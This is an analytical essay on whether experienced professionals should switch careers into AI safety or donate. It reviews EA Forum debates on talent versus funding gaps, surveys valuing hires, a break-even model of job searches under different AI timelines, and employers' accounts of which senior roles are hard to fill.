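# Should experienced professionals retrain for AI safety? Seniority against the cost of switching

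## Are people or money scarcer? The dispute behind the mid-career choice

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers technical research on making AI systems behave as people intend, known as alignment, and work on law, security and government policy. Some of this work happens in AI companies, universities and governments, and much of it in small nonprofits funded by grants.

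Someone with ten or more years in another profession who wants to help has roughly four options. They can retrain, for example by learning enough machine learning to do research. They can move into the field with the skills they already have, perhaps as a lawyer or operations director. They can help from their current job, as a civil servant working on technology policy might. Or they can keep a well-paid job and donate part of the income, known as earning to give.

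Switching is expensive because professionals lose pay. They also give up the work they would have done in their old jobs, spend time studying, and need months to become fully useful. The field's funding habits make switching harder. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* points out that grants of a year or less suit people at the start of their careers but are a real risk for anyone with a family and a mortgage.

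Whether retraining is worthwhile depends partly on whether the field is shorter of people or money. A capable newcomer is worth more than a donor if the field has money but can't find people, though the donor may be worth more if it is turning good people away for lack of money. People have argued over this since at least 2015, mostly on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Many of the contributors run, fund or advise the organisations they are discussing, so they have a stake in the answer.

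### The next person and the next dollar

A field or role is talent-constrained when one more suitable person would add more than the money needed to pay them. It is funding-constrained when suitable people are available but there is no money to employ them. The EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* page describes two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year looking for staff without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million a year, which only just covers its costs, so it cannot afford to hire the several good people who have written to ask for work.

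Suppose an employer pays a researcher $120,000 a year and would rather give up a $300,000 donation than lose that researcher for the year. Without the researcher, the employer would have the donation plus the unspent salary, $420,000 in all, so the work must be worth at least that much to the employer, or three and a half times the salary. Someone who could fill that post, and whom nobody else could replace, would have to donate more than $300,000 a year from another career to do the employer as much good, and few people can donate that much.

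The condition about replacement matters a lot. If the runner-up would have done work worth $400,000 at the same salary, the person hired adds only $20,000, which an ordinary donor could match. This difference between a worker and whoever would otherwise have had the job is the worker's counterfactual impact. An employer can value its staff very highly while the next applicant adds little.

### "Talent gaps", 2015 to 2018

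*Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) spread the idea that people were scarcer than money. It was published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Earning to give had until then been the most distinctive career path in effective altruism, and the article argued that too many people were taking it. One of its examples was AI safety, where Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research and Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, had added the $1 million it thought was needed to cover the remaining high-quality proposals. The article argued that higher salaries would not help much because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested.

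The article also predicted that the imbalance would grow. Open Philanthropy was granting only tens of millions of dollars a year but might eventually give away as much as $8 billion, while the number of people able to do the work was not about to grow on that scale. However, the article conceded one advantage of money that matters directly to people with established careers, which is that a person can give away 30% of their income but can rarely give 30% of their working week.

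Three years later, Spartz (2018) argued in *"EA" doesn't have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* that shortages should be assessed for each cause separately. Spartz estimated that charities fighting poverty needed about ten more people and about $86 million, while AI safety needed perhaps fifty people and hardly any money, since most projects were already well funded. Spartz had little confidence in the figure of fifty, and a commenter pointed out that the entire field might be no bigger than that, which would make the gap enormous.

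Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave the most useful reply, in the comments under Spartz's post. He agreed that needs differ by cause and that it is clearer to name particular skills. He explained that by "talent constrained", 80,000 Hours typically meant that people who shared the movement's aims could generally do more good through direct work than by earning to give. This claim is much narrower than it sounds, because it compares two careers for a person who can have either and doesn't cover how many people have that choice.

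### What a hire was worth in donations

The most striking numbers in the dispute come from 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). It surveyed 37 leaders and staff of effective altruism organisations, mostly at a gathering in Oakland that June; another 18 people did not respond. It asked respondents to think of a typical recent senior hire and a typical recent junior hire, and to say how much money they would need, in each case, to be "indifferent about that person having to stop working" for them or anyone else for three years.

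| Hire and year | Respondents | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $19,000,000 |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3,000,000 | $20,000,000 |
| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3,210,000 |

At face value, a senior hire was worth $1 million a year in donations, far more than most professionals could give. Respondents also rated their organisations as shorter of talent than of funding, at 2.8 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. In the open comments, one respondent asked for more mid-career people with expertise in a relevant area and experience at well-run organisations.

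There are good reasons to treat the dollar figures with caution. 80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar, yet the senior median had tripled. One might expect a change that large from two dozen quick guesses ranging from a few hundred thousand dollars to $20 million. The respondents were employers valuing their own staff, and three of the 37 worked at 80,000 Hours. Only a handful came from organisations that worked mainly on AI, including one each from OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

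"Senior" also referred to the post, typically chief executive or director of operations or research, not to a newcomer's long career elsewhere. And the question was about losing someone the organisation had already found, tested and trained, rather than the value of the next applicant.

*Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, a Forum post from October 2018, took up the complaint that organisations which prized their staff so highly hired only 30 to 50 people a year between them and turned away candidates who looked qualified. In 2019, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* offered several explanations. The respondents might be wrong, which it called "actually pretty likely", since most had thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes. They might find fundraising so easy that another donation meant little to them, in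 which case the high figures would mainly reflect the low value of money to them, not the value of staff. Finally, keeping an employee spares the organisation a new search.

The remaining explanation was that hires differ greatly in how much they add. If every hire uses up $100,000 of a manager's time each year, one who produces $150,000 of value adds a net $50,000, while one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000. A 36% gap in output becomes a fivefold gap in net value. If this explanation is right, it favours experienced people who need little supervision, at least once they know the field well enough to work alone. 80,000 Hours nonetheless advised readers not to rely on the survey for career decisions.

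By April 2019, 80,000 Hours had also withdrawn the broad slogan. Its *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* replaced "talent" with specific profiles. For AI these included machine learning researchers who understood the alignment problem, people who could run nonprofits with fewer than 50 staff, and policy experts suited to influential government posts. It added that a bottleneck usually exists because very few people fit the job, so a "talent gap" may be evidence that most people cannot easily help. Typical acceptance rates are 1 to 10%, so even an employer three times keener to hire than average would reject most applicants. This correction matters more than the $3 million to someone deciding whether to resign from a secure post.

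### A surplus, then a shortage

In 2021, effective altruism's funding appeared to have grown much faster than its membership. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement, up from roughly $10 billion in 2015, while it had about 7,400 active members. Its deliberately rough illustration of the surplus assumed a $50 billion fund yielding 2%, or $1 billion, a year. Employing 30% of 7,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million a year with nobody in the movement to spend it on. The same calculation for 2015 left $125 million.

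On this account, the scarce people were those who could think of ways to spend large sums well, run big projects and evaluate grants. An experienced manager fits that description better than a new graduate does. But the account covered all of effective altruism, and much of the new wealth was in shares of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. 80,000 Hours itself warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, and the exchange collapsed in late 2022.

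By July 2023 the complaint had reversed. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) reported, mostly from word of mouth, that funders of alignment research had more promising applications than they could pay for. People with direct knowledge largely agreed in the replies, including two organisations that were themselves asking for funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, confirmed that it could use more money. A commenter from FAR, an alignment research organisation, would still rather hire a person who met its standard than have that person donate, but thought the two options had become much closer in value. The commenter also thought that people with excellent earning potential and limited fit for AI safety might well do more as donors.

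In another reply, a commenter said Open Philanthropy staff had told them that the organisation could not hand out money fast enough because it lacked qualified people to assess AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy had spent over $70 million on AI safety in 2022, against about $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, and its median grant was $239,000, against the Fund's $19,000. An established organisation might therefore get a million dollars more easily than an unknown individual could get ten thousand. The apparent shortage of money for independent newcomers was partly a shortage of experienced grantmakers.

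Related arguments followed that autumn: capable applicants were going to waste because existing organisations could not grow fast enough to employ them, and the field needed more organisations. Founding one takes both money and someone who can lead it. This is one way a field can have too many applicants and too few senior people at once, a situation employers still described in 2025 and 2026.

### Is there really a difference?

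Some critics doubt that "constraint" is the right word, because more money and more people would each get more AI safety work done. On a factory line, by contrast, the slowest machine sets a hard limit, and speeding up the others achieves nothing. In the critics' view, calling people or money the constraint can only mean that one currently has a higher return than the other. Since large funders can shift money between research and recruitment, they should already have brought the two returns close together.

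The first half of this is correct, and 80,000 Hours accepted it. Bottlenecks are a matter of degree, and an organisation can lack both people and money, or neither, for example when its real limit is management time. But a person choosing between a job and a donation still needs to know how the returns differ. On the second half, funders can even out the returns only as fast as spending produces suitable people. A researcher may take years to train and a director longer, so a gap in returns can last even when everyone sees it.

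The objection about pay is that a shortage of people may be the same constraint as a shortage of money. A reviewer quoted in *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* drew an analogy with onions: nobody says there are no onions, only that there are none at ten rupees a kilo. If an organisation cannot find a researcher at the salary it offers, it could offer more, and if it cannot afford to, it is short of money.

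*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (2019) used ordinary labour economics to develop the point. It proposed that an employer should count as talent-constrained only if it pays competitively and still cannot hire. Low pay, it argued, deters experienced candidates most, because they give up more income, sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars, and are more likely to have dependants and a mortgage. The sense of belonging to a select group with a mission also probably makes up for less of the lost pay at 45 than at 25. The theory fits what happened in 2018, when junior applicants struggled to find any job while employers complained that they lacked managers and policy experts. But the post had no data on how these organisations' pay compared with the market, and called for a survey to collect it.

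80,000 Hours had a partial answer. If an organisation with ten equally paid staff raises its offer by 10% to attract an eleventh, and fairness requires the same rise for everyone, the new hire costs about twice the old salary. Some candidates also care little about pay, and higher pay doesn't shorten the training.

The objection seems strongest for roles that exist in other industries, such as finance or operations, where a better offer could bring in a trained person within months. It is weaker for research leaders who already understand alignment, because few such people exist at any salary. If pay keeps experienced managers out, a mid-career professional could stay in their current job and donate towards hiring one, which is worth comparing with spending the same money on a career switch.

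### After the Anthropic flotation

The balance between people and money may be about to shift again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, floated on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). The company plans to put a further 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and many employees are now rich enough to be significant donors. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

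Little of this money has arrived, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as Pollard notes, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for some of the money. Donors may also fail to keep their pledges. Critics say most signatories of the Giving Pledge, an earlier promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have yet to follow through (Fortune, 2026). Still, even a small share would matter. Pollard cites an estimate that intended giving from leading US AI companies is at least $37 billion a year across all causes. One percent of that would be $370 million, about five times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2022.

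People disagree about whether the field could use such a sum well. Some contributors to the EA Forum argue that grantmaking in its present form cannot keep up, because a few people judge proposals one by one, and the amount they can place grows with the number of grantmakers rather than the money available. Others expect the new donors to favour technical research, which is what they know, and to leave lobbying and public campaigning short of money. Critics of the AI companies fear that money from Anthropic's shareholders will steer the field away from any work that threatens the industry. Some people, with FTX in mind, also warn against basing hard-to-reverse career decisions on money that has not yet come in.

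The prospect of new donors gives an experienced professional who was planning to donate, say, $30,000 a year a reason to give soon, before that sum becomes a smaller share of any recipient's budget, or to fund work that the new donors are likely to avoid. It also strengthens the case for switching careers if you can assess grants or run a fast-growing organisation, though only if somebody hires you.

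## When a switch pays, according to arguments and models

Professionals usually have to decide whether to switch before they know if anyone will hire them. EA Forum contributors have argued about this mostly from personal experience, though one has also built a mathematical model of the decision.

### The case for switching

In *Mid-career people* (2022), Ben Snodin urged experienced professionals who sympathised with effective altruism to consider working in it full-time. The post covers work on risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI safety. Snodin had finished a PhD and spent five years in finance before joining a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020.

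Snodin's main argument is that experienced people already have useful skills and can get to work quickly. This mattered because managers in these organisations had little time. Organisations were also starting more practical projects, so they needed people other than researchers. Snodin, who had once assumed that a finance CV would not interest the Institute, thought many outsiders underrated their chances.

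The post concedes four drawbacks. The work can be insecure, and a newcomer might begin on a six-month grant. Salaries of roughly $60,000 to $150,000 compare well with British academia but badly with finance or consulting. Finding the right role can take a lot of thought, and most people should expect many rejections. Snodin believed that many more people could get such jobs than were trying to, which does not imply that most who try will succeed.

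This is one person's success story, which Snodin wrote in about nine hours while employed in the field and before FTX collapsed. One reader thought it sounded too good to be true, since such attractive jobs should draw many applicants. Snodin acknowledged that there weren't many jobs to slot into and that they often seemed "very over-subscribed". The argument about management time depends not on the funding boom but on how soon someone new to AI risk can work without close supervision, which employers disagree about.

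### Reasons to stay

Another reader of the post had savings to live on but worried about leaving a reasonably effective job for the chance of a better one. Snodin replied that someone who cares only about impact should probably accept some uncertainty, but a lot depends on how easily they could return after a year. The post suggested that people already having a big impact elsewhere should maybe "stick with that".

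People can sometimes work on AI safety without switching careers. Dan MacKinlay, in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025), suggests that employees of technology companies try to get their employer to take AI safety seriously, which doesn't involve competing for a job. One EA Forum contributor took up safety work as a hobby after years in another career, published some work and influenced other researchers, but warned that this takes free time and energy, and perhaps a less demanding job.

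Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, thinks it is bad to rush into an AI job that is a mediocre fit, and better to build skills elsewhere while waiting for a great one. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd suggested that people who don't switch could donate, spread accurate ideas about AI, and build political support for measures such as a pause. His example of a good place to donate was METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, which had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. The example also supports switching, because a donation would help only if METR could find people to hire.

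*Donating more and better is the best strategy*, another EA Forum post, makes the boldest argument for giving. Suppose you earn $100,000 and do your job 10% better than the runner-up would have. If the work is worth exactly what it costs, your taking the job adds $10,000 of value a year. Giving $10,000 to an organisation 10 times as effective as your employer would do 10 times as much good. The post cites Todd's view that the best projects in a field may be 10 times as effective as the average one, and perhaps 100 times.

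A commenter objected that the calculation assumes a dollar of salary buys a dollar's worth of work. The reply was that a well-run organisation would already have balanced its spending on staff against its other spending. But employers in this field have often claimed to value staff at several times their pay. If the $100,000 employee does $350,000 worth of work, a 10% edge is worth $35,000, and the donation does more good only if its recipient is at least 3.5 times as effective as the employer. The post also takes its examples mainly from animal welfare and does not estimate how much AI safety organisations differ in effectiveness.

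Age makes giving more attractive. In *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, an operations manager described a long search for a job in the field. A commenter replied that staying put and donating would do more good than searching "year upon year" with falling odds. The manager agreed that this might be true, but was burnt out and wanted to be personally involved. These are good reasons to change jobs, but they aren't evidence that the change does more good.

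People who choose to give also have to decide when. In March 2025, someone weighing senior operations jobs against investing to give later asked *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* One person replied that it made no sense to get rich first, with perhaps five to ten years left to get AI right. The expected giving by Anthropic's staff is another reason not to wait. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of them have close ties to effective altruism.

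### The search as a gamble

MacKinlay tries to put the choice into numbers. The model follows Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates $18,000 a year and has saved enough to spend six months looking for AI safety work. Her decision depends on five quantities:

- r, the number of suitable jobs she can apply for in a year
- p, the chance that any one application succeeds
- c, the cost of a year of searching, mostly lost pay
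- u, how much better each year in the new job is than a year in the old one, in dollars, counting her pay, her donations and the good her work does
- d, the yearly rate at which future gains lose value

A gain of u every year is worth u / d today, which is three years' gains if d = 1/3. MacKinlay suggests that people can set d from their AI timelines. Someone who expects AI to transform the world in about three years, after which their work will no longer count, would use 1/3, and someone who expects this in one year would use 1.

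A year of searching produces r × p offers on average, each worth u / d, and costs c. The search is therefore worthwhile if r × p × u / d is greater than c, which means that p must be higher than

**(c × d) / (r × u).**

The length of the search doesn't affect whether it is worthwhile, because every month has the same cost and the same odds of success. A longer runway only increases the size of the expected gain or loss.

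With illustrative values of c = $50,000, u = $100,000, r = 24 and a six-month runway, the break-even value of p is about 0.7% if d = 1/3. At that success rate, the 12 applications Alice would make in six months would give her only an 8% chance of getting any offer, but the search could still be worth trying. If d = 1, she needs a 2.1% chance per application, or a 22% chance of at least one offer.

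If Alice counts a dollar of lost income the same as a dollar donated, she breaks even if she does as much good as she would by donating the $25,000 that the six months cost her. The donation is certain to arrive, while the value of the search depends on a guess about u.

The break-even p depends heavily on that guess. If the new job pays $60,000 less and Alice stops donating her $18,000, her work has to do $178,000 worth of good a year for u to reach $100,000. If it does only $98,000 worth, u is $20,000, and with d = 1/3 the break-even p is 3.5%, or a 34% chance of any offer. If it does less than $78,000 worth, no success rate makes the search worthwhile. At u = $100,000, the search would look worthwhile to almost everybody with typical acceptance rates of 1 to 10%, so applicants should question their estimate of u before relying on a low threshold.

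### Adding the time it takes to retrain

MacKinlay assumes that the gains begin when Alice gets the job, but many people who change fields need to learn a lot before they are useful. If the gains start L years after hiring, they shrink by a factor of exp(−d × L), so u must be multiplied by that factor. The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before, with and without a two-year delay. The percentages in brackets are the corresponding chances of getting any offer within six months.

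| How long the work will count | Break-even p, useful at once | Break-even p, useful after two years |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 years (d = 0.1) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 0.25% (3%) |
| About 3 years (d = 1/3) | 0.7% (8%) | 1.4% (15%) |
| About 1 year (d = 1) | 2.1% (22%) | 15% (84%) |

Short timelines weaken the case for slow retraining far more than for quick moves. Shortening the horizon from ten years to one raises the break-even p tenfold for someone who is useful immediately, but about 60-fold for someone who needs two years to become useful. With a five-year delay and a one-year horizon, the break-even p would be over 100%, so retraining could never be worthwhile.

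These figures understate the cost of retraining because they leave out any losses during the delay. If Alice gives up $78,000 a year in pay and donations from her first day and does nothing useful for two years, the break-even p is about 5% with a three-year horizon. With a one-year horizon, she cannot break even.

Snodin told people not to worry that a field would move on while they spent two years learning a skill, since anyone who started on technical AI safety in 2015 would have had plenty of time to contribute. That advice was good in 2015 but is much riskier now. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic that AI research itself has a 60% chance of being automated by the end of 2028. Short timelines also weaken Karnofsky's advice to wait for a great fit. With a three-year horizon, a job that starts in two years has to be about twice as good as one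 available today to be worth the wait.

Few people are sure of their timeline, however. Todd described three scenarios, from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and didn't think everyone had to bet on the shortest. Someone who thinks horizons of one, three and ten years equally likely loses only about 30% of the expected gain to a two-year delay, because most of that gain comes from the ten-year case. This calculation assumes that a year of safety work is equally valuable in each case, but people who expect AI to arrive soon often think the next few years matter most. Someone who retrains slowly is betting that there is time left, which may be reasonable if they expect to be much more useful afterwards.

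Some moves are much quicker than others. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer could apply now for jobs contributing to experiments, even without a machine learning background, while a top doctoral programme is a good route to leading research. Todd says people can move into operations, communications or policy in a couple of months. 80,000 Hours exists to encourage such moves, so its estimates may be optimistic, but its ranking of which moves are quicker seems right. If timelines are short, an experienced manager or engineer who keeps doing a familiar job loses much less by switching than one who starts again as a researcher.

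### When more applicants help

Alice's gamble also affects other people, because if she is hired, somebody else would probably have taken the job. MacKinlay therefore models a year with a fixed number of jobs and a larger number of applicants. Employers can see how much good each applicant would do if hired and choose the best, but applicants don't know where they rank. Each extra applicant means one more failed search, and the field loses whatever that person would have donated during the search. In return, it gets a slightly better choice of candidates.

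Whether this is a good trade depends on how much people differ. In a light-tailed population, the best candidates are better than average but not spectacularly so. MacKinlay's light-tailed example is an exponential distribution. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and the value they would produce follows that distribution, with an average of $30,000 a year. The ten people hired would do about $98,000 worth of good each, on average. But if any one of them had not applied, the job would have gone to someone nearly as good, so a successful applicant adds just $30,000 on average. The hundredth applicant has a one in ten chance of getting a job and so adds an expected $3,000. With 1,000 applicants, that falls to $300, even though the average hire now does $167,000 worth of good. An applicant who judged the job by what its holder achieves would wrongly conclude that applying becomes more valuable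 as the number of applicants grows.

In a heavy-tailed population, a few people would contribute far more than the rest, and a wider search is more likely to find them. MacKinlay models this case with the Fréchet distribution. When the tails are fairly heavy (shape parameter 2), a tenfold increase in applicants roughly triples a successful applicant's counterfactual impact, because beating so many others suggests that the person is exceptional. The value of one more applicant still falls, but only to about a third of its earlier level, compared with a tenth in the light-tailed case.

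MacKinlay admits that nobody has measured which kind of population AI safety draws on. But the number of applicants is growing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. If applications for a fixed set of jobs rose twentyfold, one more applicant would be worth a twentieth as much as before in the light-tailed case and a little under a quarter as much in the heavy-tailed one. An experienced person applying for junior research posts would be joining this growing pool of applicants.

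MacKinlay also concludes that when tails are heavy, far too many people will apply even if they all think carefully about their counterfactual impact. In one case the ideal number of applicants is about 11,600, but people keep joining until there are 178,000. MacKinlay's explanation is that a failed search costs the field $18,000, while one more application costs Alice only $690.

This comparison seems mistaken, because the $18,000 is a whole year of lost donations and the $690 is the price of a single application. A failed six-month search costs Alice $25,000 and the field $9,000 in donations. Someone who faces the larger cost, takes a pay cut and counts only their counterfactual impact should give up sooner than would be best for the field. Crowding is a real danger if applicants credit themselves with everything the job achieves, as most people probably do.

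### How far the assumptions hold

The formula treats applications as independent, but whatever put off one employer may put off the next. MacKinlay warns that assuming independence makes the odds look too good. Suppose one in ten applicants has a 7% chance with each application and the other nine have no chance. The average chance per application is still 0.7%, but the chance of any offer from 12 applications drops from 8% to under 6%.

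Rejections also become evidence of which group an applicant is in. An applicant who started with a 10% chance of being in the stronger group should put it at less than 5% after 12 rejections, so it makes sense to stop well before the savings run out. It is worth applying for a few jobs before resigning, as MacKinlay recommends, because this gives some of the same information for some evenings' work instead of $25,000.

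Perfect hiring is harder to believe in. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complains that the people doing the hiring often lack expertise in both recruitment and the subject, have no clear idea what a good candidate looks like, and play safe by choosing people they already know. If that is right, an excellent outsider has a lower p than their ability deserves. A larger pool of applicants also helps less, because employers may not recognise an exceptional candidate.

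By assuming that every job gets filled, the model understates the value of a switch for experienced candidates in particular. If an employer would otherwise have left a senior post empty, the person who takes it displaces nobody and can count the full value of the work. A good manager may also let an organisation hire more staff, and a founder creates new jobs. MacKinlay accepts that the model doesn't fit founders. The model's results are therefore most discouraging for crowded research posts and least reliable for the hard-to-fill management jobs that Snodin had in mind.

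MacKinlay also assumes that Alice can go back to her old job if the search fails, and calls this optimistic. If a failed search instead left her with lower pay, costing her $60,000 in total, the chance of success she needs over six months would rise from 8% to about 22% in the example with d = 1/3. For anyone in a profession that is hard to re-enter, this possible loss is part of the cost of trying.

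An agreement with the current employer can remove much of that risk. A commenter on Snodin's post suggested taking a year's sabbatical, or leaving on good terms with an understanding about being rehired. Others, including a grantmaker, said people had a decent chance of getting a grant to cover several months of transition, but they said this in 2022, when money was plentiful. A grant that pays half the cost of the search halves the break-even p. MacKinlay would also treat the application as a test, and advises against quitting a job if a major funder rejects the request for a transition grant.

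## What employers say they lack, and how fast newcomers learn

A newcomer adds the most by taking a job that would otherwise stay empty. Employers in AI safety say they have many such jobs, especially for experienced people. Most public accounts of what these employers say come from organisations that train or place newcomers, or from people looking for these jobs.

The fullest account of technical teams comes from MATS, the mentoring programme, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He called the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. In spring 2026, two professionals trying to enter the field published a smaller study of management and operations jobs. They approached about 20 organisations and received one written reply and seven interviews, two of them with the same person. Most of their interviewees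 worked in governance or fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for AI safety and helping its organisations work together.

*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026) draws on conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. Kairos, which runs training programmes, and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area, published the post and used it to advertise a new programme of their own.

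These sources are less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from January 2026, is based largely on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS and also guided Teichman's report. That spring, a review of the published evidence described much the same shortages, but its author, who had been in the field for four months, warned that it relied heavily on Kidd, MATS and the staff of one funder.

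### Which jobs are hard to fill

Technical teams told MATS that they lack senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so even organisations with money hold back from hiring. In a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them. When teams do hire, they look for people who can work alone from the start. They trust their own experience of a candidate, or a respected colleague's recommendation, more than credentials or publications.

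Someone who retrains as a researcher mid-career may make this shortage worse. After a year of study, a former banker probably needs as much supervision as a new graduate. Someone who has already led a research group, perhaps in academic machine learning, could help much sooner.

AI companies also need experienced software engineers to build safety measures into products without making the models worse at coding or following instructions. But according to MATS, they fill these posts mostly from their own engineering staff. An outsider may have to join as an ordinary engineer first.

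Research managers plan projects, set goals and support researchers, often without doing research themselves. Kidd said that organisations with 10 to 30 staff want such people most, and struggle to find good managers who also have enough research experience. Yet after talking to Kidd, 80,000 Hours told readers that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well if they have some familiarity with the research. In the career-changers' study, one interviewee thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought seniority mattered more because a good manager could pick up the background in weeks.

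The answer may depend on how an employer divides the work. Kidd said that Google separates managing research from managing staff, and that MATS tries to do something similar. An experienced manager from another industry could take the staff management job without having to judge experiments.

Executives are also scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) cites two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which employers had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and director of operations. An organisation with nobody to run hiring, budgets and contracts may be unable to take on more researchers.

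The spring 2026 review added information security. Nearly half the jobs that AI companies posted on the 80,000 Hours board asked for it, but few programmes prepare security specialists for AI safety work. The author was unsure how long this demand would last, because AI models are becoming able to do more security work.

In policy, MATS heard that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and that they can learn much of this only by working in government. The 38 leaders in the field surveyed by 80,000 Hours also found policy experience hard to hire, but thought one to three years of it was plenty (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). A civil servant with fifteen years' service therefore has far more than that, although some posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a home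 in Washington or Brussels.

### What the vacancies show

Job adverts are a useful check on what employers tell interviewers, because an employer can say it needs experienced people without ever hiring one. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of adverts on the 80,000 Hours board. Research skills appeared in 43% of them, policy skills in 24% and operations skills in 19%. The higher share for research doesn't mean researchers are the hardest people to find. For leadership posts, employers mainly wanted management experience combined with operations, strategy or policy, and research skills mattered little.

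Some job adverts do ask for long experience. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals* (2026) quotes an Apollo Research advert for a head of communications with at least seven or eight years of senior experience, and an Encode advert for a chief operating officer with closer to ten. Employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, but the organisation's *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* notes that they may not advertise these roles.

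The number of openings is also modest. One of the two career-changers searched four job boards for five weeks in 2025 and found 25 AI safety jobs that matched an operations and management background, or about 20 a month for everyone with similar skills. A leader of a small research organisation told the pair that hiring for such roles was not among its main problems, because a personal referral had recently filled its last difficult vacancy. The field may have a real shortage even if many employers have no vacancies at a given moment.

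*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap* reports that research roles often attract dozens of qualified people. Other roles attract hundreds of applications, but often only zero to five candidates are competent, share the organisation's aim of reducing AI risk, and know enough about the field. Employers call this knowledge "context", and it covers AI risk, the organisations working on it and their internal debates. The figures are based on impressions and anecdotes, and the article doesn't name the employers.

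Suppose 300 people apply for a job and three meet all the requirements. The average chance of getting it is 0.3%, but those three each have about a one-in-three chance and the other 297 have almost none. If hiring works like this, an experienced manager who lacks only context on AI safety has a lot to gain from acquiring it, and a low acceptance rate is a poor guide to their chances afterwards.

### How long does it take to learn the field?

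Several people in the career-changers' study thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks to do most management and operations jobs. They said that professional judgement and outside contacts take years or even decades to build. One employer had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. The newcomer reportedly learned the field in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. This is a single success, and the study gives no figures for it.

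Sophie Kim is even more optimistic. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) suggests that mid-career professionals could learn enough about AI safety from perhaps a week's reading and a weekend workshop. Kim wants organisers to seek out people with strong records instead of waiting for applications. She bases this on Praxis, an event that invited champion debaters, gave them reading and two days of talks, then helped interested participants apply for jobs and programmes. Transition grants would follow, then introductions to possible co-founders or employers.

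Kim also recommends leaving the field's internal disagreements out of such workshops, since motivated people can study them later. But knowledge of these disagreements is part of what employers complain is missing. A weekend workshop may therefore persuade someone to switch without preparing them for a senior job.

A commenter on Kim's post thought that an operations hire might start with the basics and pick up the rest, but was sceptical about other roles. The commenter believed that most people need help to understand how someone with a very different view of the world thinks. In a comment on the career-changers' study, a critic who had run a small AI safety group doubted that anyone could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards. The critic argued that an employer could hire an accountant who would only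 ever do accounting, but that a manager without a grasp of strategy would be hard to promote. The critic admitted to having little management experience.

The dispute matters because delay reduces the expected gain. In the earlier model of the job search, a newcomer who needs five weeks to become useful loses about 3% of that gain if the work will count for about three years, and one who needs a year loses 28%. With a one-year horizon, the losses are roughly 9% and 63%.

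Much of the disagreement seems to arise because people are describing different jobs. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as running programmes or developing staff. They think an experienced professional can usually do hard ops without knowing AI safety, while soft ops requires enough knowledge of the field to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss. 80,000 Hours likewise expects a lower bar for well-defined work such as building IT systems. In the career-changers' study, the person with the most hiring experience valued nonprofit experience in operations staff more than experience in AI safety. Nonprofit staff already know about grant cycles and compliance rules.

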